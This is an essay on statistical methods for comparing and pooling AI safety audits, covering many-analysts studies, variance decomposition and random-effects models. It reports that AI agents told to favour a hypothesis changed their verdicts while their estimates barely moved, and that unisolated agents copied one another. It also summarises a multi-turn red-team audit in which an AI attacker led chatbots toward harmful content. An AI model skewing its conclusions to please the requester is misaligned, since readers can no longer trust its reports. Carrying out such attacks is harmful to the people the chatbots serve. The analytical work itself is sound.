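In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) accept that researchers should specify their hypotheses carefully, but say their study deliberately copied a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might suit it. AI audits often start the same way. The question "How often does this chatbot give dangerous advice?" is at least as vague as the question about referees, and readers of the published audits face the resulting disagreement whatever its cause.

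Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) tested the objection directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*. They asked 146 teams to estimate how a US immigration programme affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

| Stage | What the organisers fixed | Range of the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
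| 1 | The question and the source of the data | 3.1 points |
| 2 | Also the groups to compare | 4.0 points |
| 3 | Also the cleaned dataset | 2.4 points |

When the teams got a more precise question in the second stage, their estimates spread further apart, largely because some teams didn't fully follow the instructions. Those instructions should have led every team to the same sample, yet the middle half of the sample sizes still spanned 29,144 people. The spread fell below its starting point only when the teams also received cleaned data. It was then about a quarter lower than at the start, but the fall in variance was not statistically significant.

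Vague questions probably explain some of the disagreement in earlier studies, but most of it remains when the questions are made precise. How carefully teams follow a shared method also matters, so two audits that cite the same protocol may still have scored their outputs differently.

### AI agents as analysts

Many-analysts studies with human teams are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using AI agents instead. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each one 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams.

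Claude Code's models differed from one another about as much as the human teams' models did. Codex ran about as many models as the human teams, but its models were more alike, with a median similarity of 0.70 compared with about 0.45 for the other two groups, on a scale where 1 means identical choices.

The agents' estimates were broadly in line with the humans', but Claude Code's varied significantly less on housing, health and a combined scale of support. Only 4% of its estimates were significantly positive, compared with 19% of the humans'. Half of its runs used the same 13 countries as a well-known earlier paper, but only a quarter of the human teams did. A reviewer who relied on such agents could therefore underestimate how much human teams differ.

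Gao and Xiao ran 150 Claude Code agents on six hypotheses like those of Menkveld and colleagues, using ten years of trades in a fund that tracks large US companies. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents disagreed widely, often because of a single choice. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it rose by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by about 5%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points.

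When Gao and Xiao repeated this stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares. The middle half of their volume estimates spanned only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who saw only the Codex results could easily have taken this close agreement for a fact about the market, when most of it came from a shared habit of counting shares.

The Claude agents also tended to make the same choices. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams chose, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. The choice of measure also depended on the model, with 87% of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet model using one standard statistic for market efficiency and every agent running its Opus model using another.

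Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each agent's report and let the agents revise. This changed the spread very little, although 42% of the agents changed their measure. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports had a much larger effect. Within groups of agents that converged on a measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly through imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents counting dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars, which is hard to explain as a considered judgment about the better measure.

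### Instructions that change the verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs concluding that immigration reduces support for social policies rose from 2 of 20 under the neutral instructions to 18 under the new ones. Yet its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the range of chance. Codex was much less affected, with the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rising from 3 to 5.

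Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts without a stated rule. In the neutral condition, half of its conclusions quoted a decision rule from its plan, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant. After it was instructed to seek support, only two conclusions did. Telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis had a much smaller effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5, and Codex's from 3 to 4.

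Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran four AI models about 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one on football referees, and specified exactly which quantity to estimate. They also varied the framing, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for significant results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

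A separate AI checker reviewed every run for invalid methods. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the differences between framings but didn't eliminate them. The checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own model's runs, the lowest share of the four. That may reflect better work, but a checker from outside the group would have been more convincing.

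When AI agents carry out the audits, twenty runs of one agent are not twenty independent teams, because they share the model's tendencies. Using several companies' models should help, although AI judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The agents should also work in isolation. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied one another's outputs. An agent with web access could also look up a well-known failure rate.

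Scoring may be especially vulnerable to leading instructions. In the immigration study, a reader could ignore Claude Code's verdict and look at its estimates, which had hardly changed. But a failure rate is calculated from verdicts, one for each output, so an instruction to look hard for failures could change the rate by changing those verdicts. Neither experiment tested this kind of scoring, so the size of the effect is unknown. Auditors can reduce the risk by deciding what counts as a failure before they collect any outputs, and they should publish the full instructions they gave to every agent.

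### What carries over to AI audits

Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) divide the variation between studies into parts that come from the populations studied, the research designs and the analyses. Huntington-Klein and Portner cite this work as evidence that, in psychology, researchers' choices may add more variation than differences between populations do. In an AI audit, the population corresponds roughly to the systems tested, the design to the test items and how outputs are collected, and the analysis to the judge and the scoring rule.

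Most many-analysts studies vary only the analysis, so they are a good guide to how much teams differ when they score the same stored outputs. But auditors also choose their own prompts and often test different systems. These choices should usually add variation, so results ought to differ more between fully independent audits than they do from scoring alone.

As in football and finance, competent audit teams with honest intentions can be expected to reach different numbers, and their expertise does little to predict how much they differ. Teams in those fields differed by about one standard error, but that figure shouldn't be applied to audits. The standard error shrinks as an audit collects more outputs, while the variation that comes from scoring doesn't, so the ratio of spread to standard error in one study doesn't apply to a study of a different size.

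Scoring an AI system's answers may also leave fewer choices open than analysing a large survey. In the sample of 100 published studies, 44% of the reanalyses of experiments came within the narrow tolerance of the original effect size, compared with 28% for observational studies. Auditors create their own data under controlled conditions, so their work is closer to an experiment. But "harmful" is harder to define than most experimental outcomes.

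Estimates from AI audits themselves would be better. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint testing exercises, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. How much a reviewer can learn from such an exercise depends on what the teams were free to choose. If they agree on the prompts and scoring rules beforehand, the results can reveal differences in how they carried out the tests, but not how much their results would have differed if each team had used its own methods. If two companies each run different tests on the other's models, a reviewer can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the model.

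Two studies of AI outputs come closer to measuring how much independent teams differ. The broadcasters' news audit found large differences between its sets of answers, but these reflect both the grading and the answers themselves. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's grid separates the effect of the judge from that of the prompts. However, its five safety tests defined failure quite differently, so teams working from one definition would probably differ less.

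### A two-part study for a reviewer

A reviewer who needs to know how much independent teams usually differ on one kind of audit can commission a small study. It starts with a written brief specifying the system and version, the kind of user and request, the harm in question, and how serious an output has to be to count as a failure. The brief doesn't supply test items, a judge or any earlier failure rate.

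The reviewer recruits twelve teams, asks each what failure rate it expects, and randomly assigns six to a building group and six to a scoring group. Each building team creates its own test from the brief, collects 200 outputs and scores them. The reviewer then picks 50 outputs at random from each of the six tests and sends all 300 to every scoring team, without the builders' verdicts. Each scoring team writes its own rubric and reports one failure rate. No team sees another's results, and the reviewer commits to publishing all twelve rates.

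Suppose the results are as follows:

- scoring teams: 31%, 35%, 38%, 41%, 44% and 51%
- building teams: 22%, 31%, 37%, 42%, 49% and 59%

Both groups average 40%, but the building teams' rates are more spread out. The scoring teams' rates have a variance of about 50 squared percentage points. All of that comes from scoring, because every team had the same outputs. The building teams' rates have a variance of 172, which includes scoring, test design and sampling error:

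building variance = scoring variance + design variance + sampling variance

The sampling variance for 200 outputs at a 40% failure rate is 0.4 × 0.6/200, or 12 squared percentage points. The design variance is the remainder, 172 − 50 − 12 = 110 squared percentage points.

| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 50 | 7.0 points |
| Test design | 110 | 10.5 points |
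| Sampling error | 12 | 3.5 points |
| All three | 172 | 13.1 points |

In this example, test design accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance between the building teams, and scoring accounts for a little under a third. The subtraction assumes that the building teams' scoring varied as much as the scoring teams' did. If some teams score harshly only on certain kinds of test, that variation will be counted as design variance. The estimated design variance can also be negative by chance, in which case the reviewer should report the negative number instead of zero.

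With only six teams in each group, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the scoring standard deviation runs from about 4 to 17 points. Even if test design and sampling added no variance, the ratio of the building teams' variance to the scoring teams' would be at least this large about one time in ten. With nine teams in each group, the same ratio would just reach the usual 5% threshold. AI agents could supply extra teams cheaply, but their results may vary less than the human teams' results, so the two should be kept separate.

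The reviewer should also check whether several builders took their prompts from the same public list. If they did, the result would no longer estimate how much independent tests differ, though it may still reflect how auditors actually work.

### Using the estimate on published audits

The reviewer can now return to five audits of 100 outputs each, with failure rates of 36%, 39%, 41%, 44% and 47%. Their standard deviation is 4.3 points, which is ordinary if only sampling error separates them. But suppose that the five teams claim to have built and scored their tests independently. The sampling variance for 100 outputs is 24, so the expected standard deviation is

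√(24 + 50 + 110) ≈ 13.6 points

The audits have less than a third of the expected spread. If the invented study's figures were exact, five independent audits would agree this closely a little under 2% of the time. Allowing roughly for the small number of teams in the study raises that to a little over 2%. The audits passed the test for excess agreement, but this comparison is fairly strong evidence that variation is missing.

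The separate figures for scoring and design are useful because audits often share only part of their instrument. If the five teams wrote their own test items but used a common judge and scoring rule, the scoring variance drops out and the expected standard deviation is √(24 + 110), or about 11.6 points. If they used common test items but scored the outputs in their own ways, it is somewhat less than √(24 + 50), or about 8.6 points, because the shared items also remove part of the sampling error. The observed 4.3 points is low in every case, but five audits would show a spread that small about 3% of the time with a common judge and about 9% of the time with common items. Learning that the teams had shared their test items would therefore make the close agreement much less surprising.

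## Deciding whether and how to pool the audits

Close agreement among five audits is not surprising if they all used the same test items. Their results also provide less evidence than five results from separate sets of items would. A reviewer who pools the audits into one estimate has to account for the shared items, and sometimes it is better not to pool them.

### When to leave the audits separate

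An average of rates that measure different things usually doesn't estimate anything. In the health audit, 49.6% of answers were problematic, and in the broadcasters' news audit, 45% had significant issues. The average, about 47%, isn't the rate of any kind of failure.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Johnson, 2026) applied this rule strictly. Only 8 of its 66 studies were similar enough to pool. Johnson pooled results only when there were at least four estimates for the same kind of task and the same AI model. Johnson gave no overall figure across models because it wouldn't have been meaningful.

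A wide spread of results alone is no reason to avoid pooling audits. Brini and Leung criticise researchers who abandon a meta-analysis because the results vary. They would pool studies of remote care for diabetes and for lung disease if the question was whether remote care helps people with chronic illness in general. A reviewer could likewise pool audits of different kinds of dangerous advice if somebody needs the average and the report also gives the results for each kind separately.

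A better reason to refuse to pool is that there are too few independent instruments. A 95% interval extends on each side of the average by the standard error times a multiplier, which is larger when the reviewer has to estimate the spread from only a few results. The multiplier is 12.7 with two instruments, 4.3 with three, 3.2 with four and 2.3 with ten. Twenty audits that all use one instrument don't help, because the reviewer can't tell from them how much the rate would have changed with another instrument.

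The reviewer should also hold off on pooling the audits if nobody has measured the judge's errors. An average flag rate of 40% could mean a true failure rate of about 41% if the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, or 20% if it catches 80% and wrongly flags 30%. Until people have labelled a sample of the outputs, the reviewer can report only how often this judge flags them.

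What to do therefore depends on why the audits agree:

| Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Real regularity, with similar rates from different instruments | Pool with a random-effects model and give a prediction interval |
| Fixed test set | Report the rate for that test set, and count its audits as one instrument in any wider estimate |
| Shared judge | Re-score with other judges and human labels, then group the audits by judge |
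| Selective publication | Don't pool the published audits alone; add unpublished results, or use only audits whose results had to be published |
| Cannot tell | List the rates separately, and show how the uncertainty changes under different assumptions |

Pooling ten teams' results on the same 80 coding tasks gives a very precise failure rate for those tasks, but not for AI-written code in general. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the questions in one test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions.

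### Common-effect and random-effects models

A common-effect model assumes that every audit estimates the same true failure rate, θ, and misses it only by sampling error:

*y*ᵢ = θ + *e*ᵢ

A random-effects model lets each audit have its own true rate, which differs from the average rate μ by *u*ᵢ:

*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

The variance of *u*ᵢ is the between-study variance, τ². A common-effect model weights each audit by 1/*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is its standard error, and a random-effects model weights it by 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²). Suppose one audit has 10,000 outputs, another has 100, and both find rates near 40%. The large audit gets 99% of the weight in a common-effect model. If true rates vary between audits with a standard deviation of 10 points, it gets only about 55% in a random-effects model, because a larger sample doesn't make the audit's instrument more typical.

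Brini and Leung stress that this choice is conceptual and depends on whether the studies should share one true value. They accept a common-effect model for a trial in which several sites follow the same protocol, draw participants from the same source and measure the same outcomes. The closest equivalent here would be five laboratories running the same test on the same version of a system with the same judge. The pooled rate would then describe that instrument, not AI systems in general.

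A low Cochran's Q is a poor reason to choose the common-effect model. Suppose the true rates of five audits vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each audit has 100 outputs. The Q test will miss this variation about two-thirds of the time, and a reviewer who then uses a common-effect model will report an interval about 30% too narrow. I² is no more reliable with few studies. Von Hippel calculates that if real differences account for 80% of the variation between seven studies, I² will average only 52%.

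Correlated errors across audits make Q smaller, so a rule that selects the common-effect model whenever Q is low will tend to give the narrowest intervals to the audits that are least independent. Choosing a random-effects model doesn't solve this, because near-identical rates give an estimated τ² of zero, and the standard versions of the two models then give the same result.

### Modelling the counts directly

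Both models usually treat a failure rate as a normally distributed number with a known standard error, which works badly when failures are rare. A logistic mixed model uses the counts instead. If audit *i* finds *f*ᵢ failures in *n*ᵢ outputs, then

*f*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = μ + *u*ᵢ

The left side of the second line is the log odds of failure, which can take any value, so the model never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%. The model can also use audits with no failures.

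The reviewer can add terms for anything else that makes results similar. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers ran each medical case 20 times and gave every case its own term, because repeated answers to the same case aren't independent. In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend such models for AI evaluation in general. Their software handles attempts within test items, items within subjects, and several AI models tested on the same tasks.

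These models estimate each audit's rate partly from the other audits, which statisticians call partial pooling. If a small audit finds no failures in 20 outputs, its estimated rate will be somewhat above zero, because the other audits make a true rate of zero unlikely. Luettgau and colleagues value partial pooling for tests with fewer than 20 results. But if most of the audits share a faulty judge, partial pooling will move a sound audit's estimate towards the wrong rate found by the others.

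NIST fitted logistic-type mixed models to results from 22 AI models. On two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are valid, a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On the tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more between questions. Very different patterns can therefore produce the same average, and a pooled rate hides those differences.

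A reviewer also has to be careful when converting the result back into a percentage. If two instruments give failure rates of 5% and 60%, the average rate is 32.5%, but the midpoint of their log odds corresponds to 22%. The 22% is the rate for a typical instrument and the 32.5% is the average over both, so a report should state which it gives.

### The Hartung–Knapp adjustment when rates are almost identical

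Standard random-effects methods estimate τ² and then treat the estimate as exact. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* explains that this can make inferences inaccurate, especially with few studies. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment calculates the standard error of the average from the observed spread of the results and uses the larger multipliers given above. For *k* audits of equal precision, the standard error is the standard deviation of their rates divided by √*k*.

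Brini and Leung recommend the adjustment over the older default, mainly because it usually gives wider and more realistic intervals. But when failure rates are near-identical, the adjusted interval is so narrow that it makes reviewers far too confident, because its width depends on the suspiciously small spread between audits. For example, five audits of 100 outputs each might have failure rates of 40%, 41%, 40%, 39% and 40%. Their standard deviation is 0.7 points, so the adjusted standard error is 0.7/√5, or about 0.3 points. With five audits the multiplier is 2.8, which gives an interval from 39.1% to 40.9%. The unadjusted interval runs from 35.7% to 44.3%, nearly five times as wide.

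Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version that prevents this. It keeps the larger multiplier but doesn't let the standard error fall below the unadjusted one. For these five audits, the modified interval is 34% to 46%. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, recommend reporting the results of more conventional methods alongside the adjusted ones. With near-identical audits, the reviewer should report the modified interval together with those conventional results. Even the modified interval assumes the audits are independent.

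### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average failure rate. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true rate of a new, comparable audit is expected to fall. If SE is the standard error of the average, the interval is

μ ± multiplier × √(τ² + SE²)

The six invented building teams, who each designed and scored their own test, show the difference. Their rates ran from 22% to 59%, with an average of 40% and a variance of 172 squared percentage points. Sampling error accounts for 12 of these, so τ² is 160. The confidence interval for the average is 26% to 54%, but the prediction interval is about 5% to 75%. Some software uses a slightly larger multiplier, which would make the prediction interval wider. Adding teams would narrow the confidence interval towards a point, but the prediction interval would stay wide because the tests really do give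 different rates.

Johnson's meta-analysis shows how much the prediction interval can change the meaning of a result. GPT-4 had a pooled sensitivity of 0.83, meaning that it identified about 83% of the people who had a mental health condition. The 95% confidence interval was 0.38 to 0.97, but the prediction interval was 0.02 to 1.00, so in a new setting GPT-4 might have missed nearly everyone with a condition or no one. Quoting only the 0.83 would have hidden almost everything the studies showed about how results vary. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are of little use for judging current models.

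Part of that width comes from having only four estimates. The pooled studies also tested AI models against different standards, from symptom questionnaires to psychiatrists' diagnoses, and covered depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk. Johnson grouped these conditions because each had too few studies to pool separately.

A narrow prediction interval needs checking too. For GPT-3.5, Johnson reports a specificity (the share of people without a condition whom the model correctly cleared) of 0.96, with a prediction interval of 0.95 to 0.96. I² was 82%, which can be compatible with such a narrow interval because I² measures a share of the variation, not its size. But four estimates are very few for such a precise prediction. Brini and Leung suggest having ten or more studies for routine use of prediction intervals and, with fewer studies, using a method that repeatedly resamples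 the data.

When audits share an instrument, the prediction interval applies only to new audits that also use it. For the five near-identical audits, the estimate of τ² is zero, so the prediction interval is the same narrow range as the confidence interval. A team with its own test items and judge could easily find a rate outside that range.

### Grouping audits by test set and judge

A multilevel model can keep audits with a shared instrument together. If audit *i* uses test set *s* and judge *d*, its log odds of failure are

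μ + *t*ₛ + *j*_d + *v*ᵢ

where *t*ₛ is the effect of the test set, *j*_d the effect of the judge, and *v*ᵢ everything peculiar to the audit. Audits with the same judge have the same *j*_d, so the model doesn't treat their agreement as separate evidence about μ.

A reviewer can separate the effects of test sets and judges only if the audits combine them in different ways. If every audit that used a particular test set also used the same judge, the reviewer can't tell which of them raised the rate and should treat the pair as a single instrument. Re-scoring stored outputs with other judges would supply the missing combinations.

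The reviewer also needs enough test sets and judges to estimate how much each kind of effect varies. With only a few, ordinary software often estimates a variance as zero, which makes the average look too certain. For this reason, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, uses a Bayesian model, with separate terms for the AI model, the study and the training method. In a Bayesian model, the reviewer states beforehand how large each variance is likely to be, then updates that estimate with the data. Data from only three instruments won't change the estimate much, so the reviewer should show the result under several starting assumptions.

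Robust variance methods avoid estimating these correlations. The reviewer puts all audits that might share errors into one group and adds up their weighted deviations from the average before squaring:

variance of the average = Σ (group's sum of *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*))²/(Σ*w*ᵢ)²

The outer sum in the numerator runs over groups. If all the audits in a group are too high, their deviations add up and increase the variance, whatever the exact correlation between them.

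These methods need many independent groups. A common rule of thumb for the uncorrected version is about 40. Small-sample corrections allow fewer, but become unreliable when the corrected calculation has fewer than about four degrees of freedom. Many collections of audits don't contain even four independent groups. Overlapping links reduce the number further. If audits A and B share a test set and B and C share a judge, all three belong in the same group.

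Hossain and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can matter. In samples of 100 pairs of responses, they used ten AI judges to test whether one set was better than the other. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Both analyses used the same votes, so the extra significant results came only from counting correlated votes as separate evidence.

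### The effective number of studies

The effective number of studies is how many independent studies would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. For *k* equally precise audits whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

This follows from the variance of an average of correlated errors. If the errors of ten audits have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent audits is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

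| Correlation between ten audits | Effective number of studies | Width of the interval, compared with independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 times |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 times |

The hard part is estimating ρ. It is the share of an audit's error variance that is common to all the audits, so a study of independent teams can provide an estimate. In the invented study of twelve teams, scoring contributed a variance of 50 squared percentage points and test design contributed 110. For audits of 100 outputs, sampling error adds 24, bringing the total to 184. If ten audits share only a judge and scoring rule, ρ is 50/184, or 0.27, and they count as 2.9 independent audits. If they share only the test design, ρ is about 0.60 and they count as 1.6. If they share both, ρ is about 0.87 and they count as 1.1.

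Published correlations between AI judges' errors can suggest values of ρ to try. Hossain and colleagues found correlations from 0.13 to 0.28 across 68 subsets of their judges, and Kohli found an average of 0.39. But those judges all scored the same items, so these correlations are not estimates of ρ for audits.

If no good estimate exists, the reviewer can work out how large ρ would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose ten audits of 100 outputs average 44%, and the reviewer wants to say that the true rate is below 50%. If the audits are independent, the margin of error is 3.1 points. If any correlation comes from overlapping outputs, and so doesn't add to each audit's own error, the interval reaches 50% when ρ is about 0.31. The reviewer therefore can't safely make the claim if the audits share a third or more of their outputs.

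The formula also assumes that the correlations between pairs of audits are fairly similar. Kohli checked this with a second calculation that allows for unequal correlations and got 2.16 effective judges instead of 2.18. When audits fall into separate groups, as they often do, one average correlation can mislead, and it is better to show the groups.

Cleverer weighting recovers little of the lost information. Kohli tried several established ways of combining the nine judges' votes, including some that used the correct answers. None closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. For a collection of similar audits, one audit with a new instrument will usually add more than further analysis of the existing ones.

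### Six audits with three instruments

Suppose six audits, each of 100 outputs, report failure rates of 42%, 40%, 41%, 43%, 25% and 58%. The first four used the same test items, judge and scoring rule, but each collected its own outputs. The other two each built their own instrument.

Naive pooling adds up the counts, which gives 249 failures in 600 outputs, or 41.5%. The standard error is √(0.415 × 0.585/600), or 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 38% to 45%. Four of the six rates lie inside that interval, so the pooled rate looks like a good summary.

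But Q is about 23, when it would be about 5 if the six audits shared one true rate, so they clearly don't. A random-effects model with the Hartung–Knapp adjustment widens the interval to about 30% to 53%. This is still too narrow, because the model treats the four audits that share an instrument as four separate pieces of evidence that rates are usually near 41%.

The reviewer should therefore treat each instrument as one observation. The first four audits count as a single result, their average of 41.5%, and the other two results are 25% and 58%. The three results have a mean of 41.5% and a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which gives a standard error of 16.5/√3, or 9.5 points. With only three instruments, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3, so the interval runs from 0.5% to 82.5%.

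The average stays the same only because the shared instrument's rate is exactly halfway between the other two. If that rate had been 50%, averaging over audits would have given about 47% and averaging over instruments about 44%. Averaging over audits gives the shared instrument two-thirds of the weight because four teams used it. If the instrument causes identical errors in all four audits, this average is only as precise as an equal average of two independent instruments, while averaging equally over instruments gives the precision of three.

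Robust variance methods would fail here. The four shared audits' deviations cancel out exactly, so their group adds nothing to the variance, and the uncorrected interval is 34% to 49%. With only three groups, this coincidence makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

An interval from 0.5% to 82.5% is an honest answer to the question of what similar instruments would find on average, but it's nearly useless. (A calculation with log odds gives 11% to 80%, which is hardly better.) The results for each instrument are much more informative:

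| Instrument | Audits | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 166 of 400 | 41.5% | 37% to 46% |
| B | 1 | 25 of 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% |
| C | 1 | 58 of 100 | 58% | 48% to 67% |

None of the intervals overlap, so the main finding is that the failure rate depends heavily on the instrument or on some other difference between the audits, such as the systems they tested. A reviewer could write: "Six audits used three instruments, which gave failure rates of 41.5%, 25% and 58%. We do not give a pooled rate because three instruments are too few to estimate one usefully." Readers can then judge which instrument best matches the situation they care about.

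A stronger assumption would give a narrower interval. If the reviewer wants the average for these three instruments and makes no claim about others, only sampling error matters, and the interval is 37% to 46%. This assumption may be reasonable if a regulator has chosen the three as its official tests.

Alternatively, the reviewer could borrow the spread between instruments from another study. With the scoring and design variances from the invented study of twelve teams, the interval for the average would be 26% to 57%. This is much narrower than 0.5% to 82.5%, but mostly because the reviewer has assumed that those variances also apply to these audits, so the report should state that assumption next to the interval. Even under that assumption, the true rate for a fourth instrument could be anywhere from about 13% to 70%.

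### A pooled rate that fits almost no system

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested chatbots against harms named in a Canadian bill. In each test, an AI attacker had up to 20 turns to lead the chatbot from a harmless subject to harmful content. The attacker succeeded in 145 of 420 tests, or 35%. Steel and colleagues warn that this figure combines results from systems that nearly always refuse and systems that routinely comply.

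They tested three of the four products both as consumer apps and through the interface that software developers use, which makes seven systems with 60 tests each:

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini, app | 67% |
| Gemini, developer interface | 62% |
| ChatGPT, developer interface | 62% |
| ChatGPT, app | 38% |
| Claude, app | 7% |
| Meta AI, app | 5% |
| Claude, developer interface | 2% |

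Only the ChatGPT app comes close to the pooled rate of 35%, and the other six systems are at least 27 points away from it. The pooled rate also depends on how many systems of each kind the researchers included. It would be 29% for the four apps alone and 42% for the three developer interfaces alone.

The 420 tests weren't independent, because the researchers attacked each system three times for each combination of harmful goal and language. In 27% of the 140 combinations, the three attempts had mixed outcomes. That implies a correlation of about 0.6 between attempts, which makes the 420 tests worth about 190 independent ones. An interval of about 30% to 39% around the 35% rate is therefore too narrow, because it treats all 420 tests as independent.

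Variation between the systems matters even more. If the reviewer treats the seven systems as a random sample, the interval for the average widens to about 7% to 62%. Even that interval doesn't account for the systems coming from only four companies, or for uncertainty in the scoring, since one AI model judged every conversation, though human editors reviewed many of its verdicts.

The audit also shows that two versions of a model can have near-identical overall rates but differ widely by type of content. Google released a new version of Gemini during the research, so the team repeated the developer-interface tests. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time on the old version and 62% on the new one. But successful attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those seeking cyberbullying content rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The counts are small, and Steel and colleagues treat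 them as directional, but anyone who pooled the two versions because their overall rates were similar would have missed these changes.

### What a pooled report should disclose

Recent NIST guidance covers parts of this problem. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments in January 2026 on draft practices, which include a section on analysing and reporting results. In its February report, NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

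The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators use the same scoring criteria and graders for every system in a comparison, and check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The document does not cover tests that try to break a system's safeguards, or how to interpret results. If separate teams follow its advice by adopting the same grader, their audits will be less independent, so a pooled report has to show which grader each audit used.

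The report should give readers enough information to undo the pooling and try another method:

- the estimand, including the systems, the kind of request and the severity threshold
- the number of audits, of independent instruments and of separate test items, as well as the total number of outputs
- each audit's failures and denominator, with its test set, judge, scoring rule and funder
- the judge's measured error rates, and whether the reviewer corrected for them
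- which audits the reviewer left out, including any known but unpublished ones, and why
- the pooling model, the weights and the reason for choosing them
- Q with its degrees of freedom and left-tail p-value, and the estimate of τ² before any negative value becomes zero
- the confidence interval with and without the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, and the prediction interval if there are enough instruments to calculate one
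- the assumed correlation between audits, where it came from, and the value at which the conclusion would change
- the failure rate for each instrument, placed next to the pooled rate and not in an appendix
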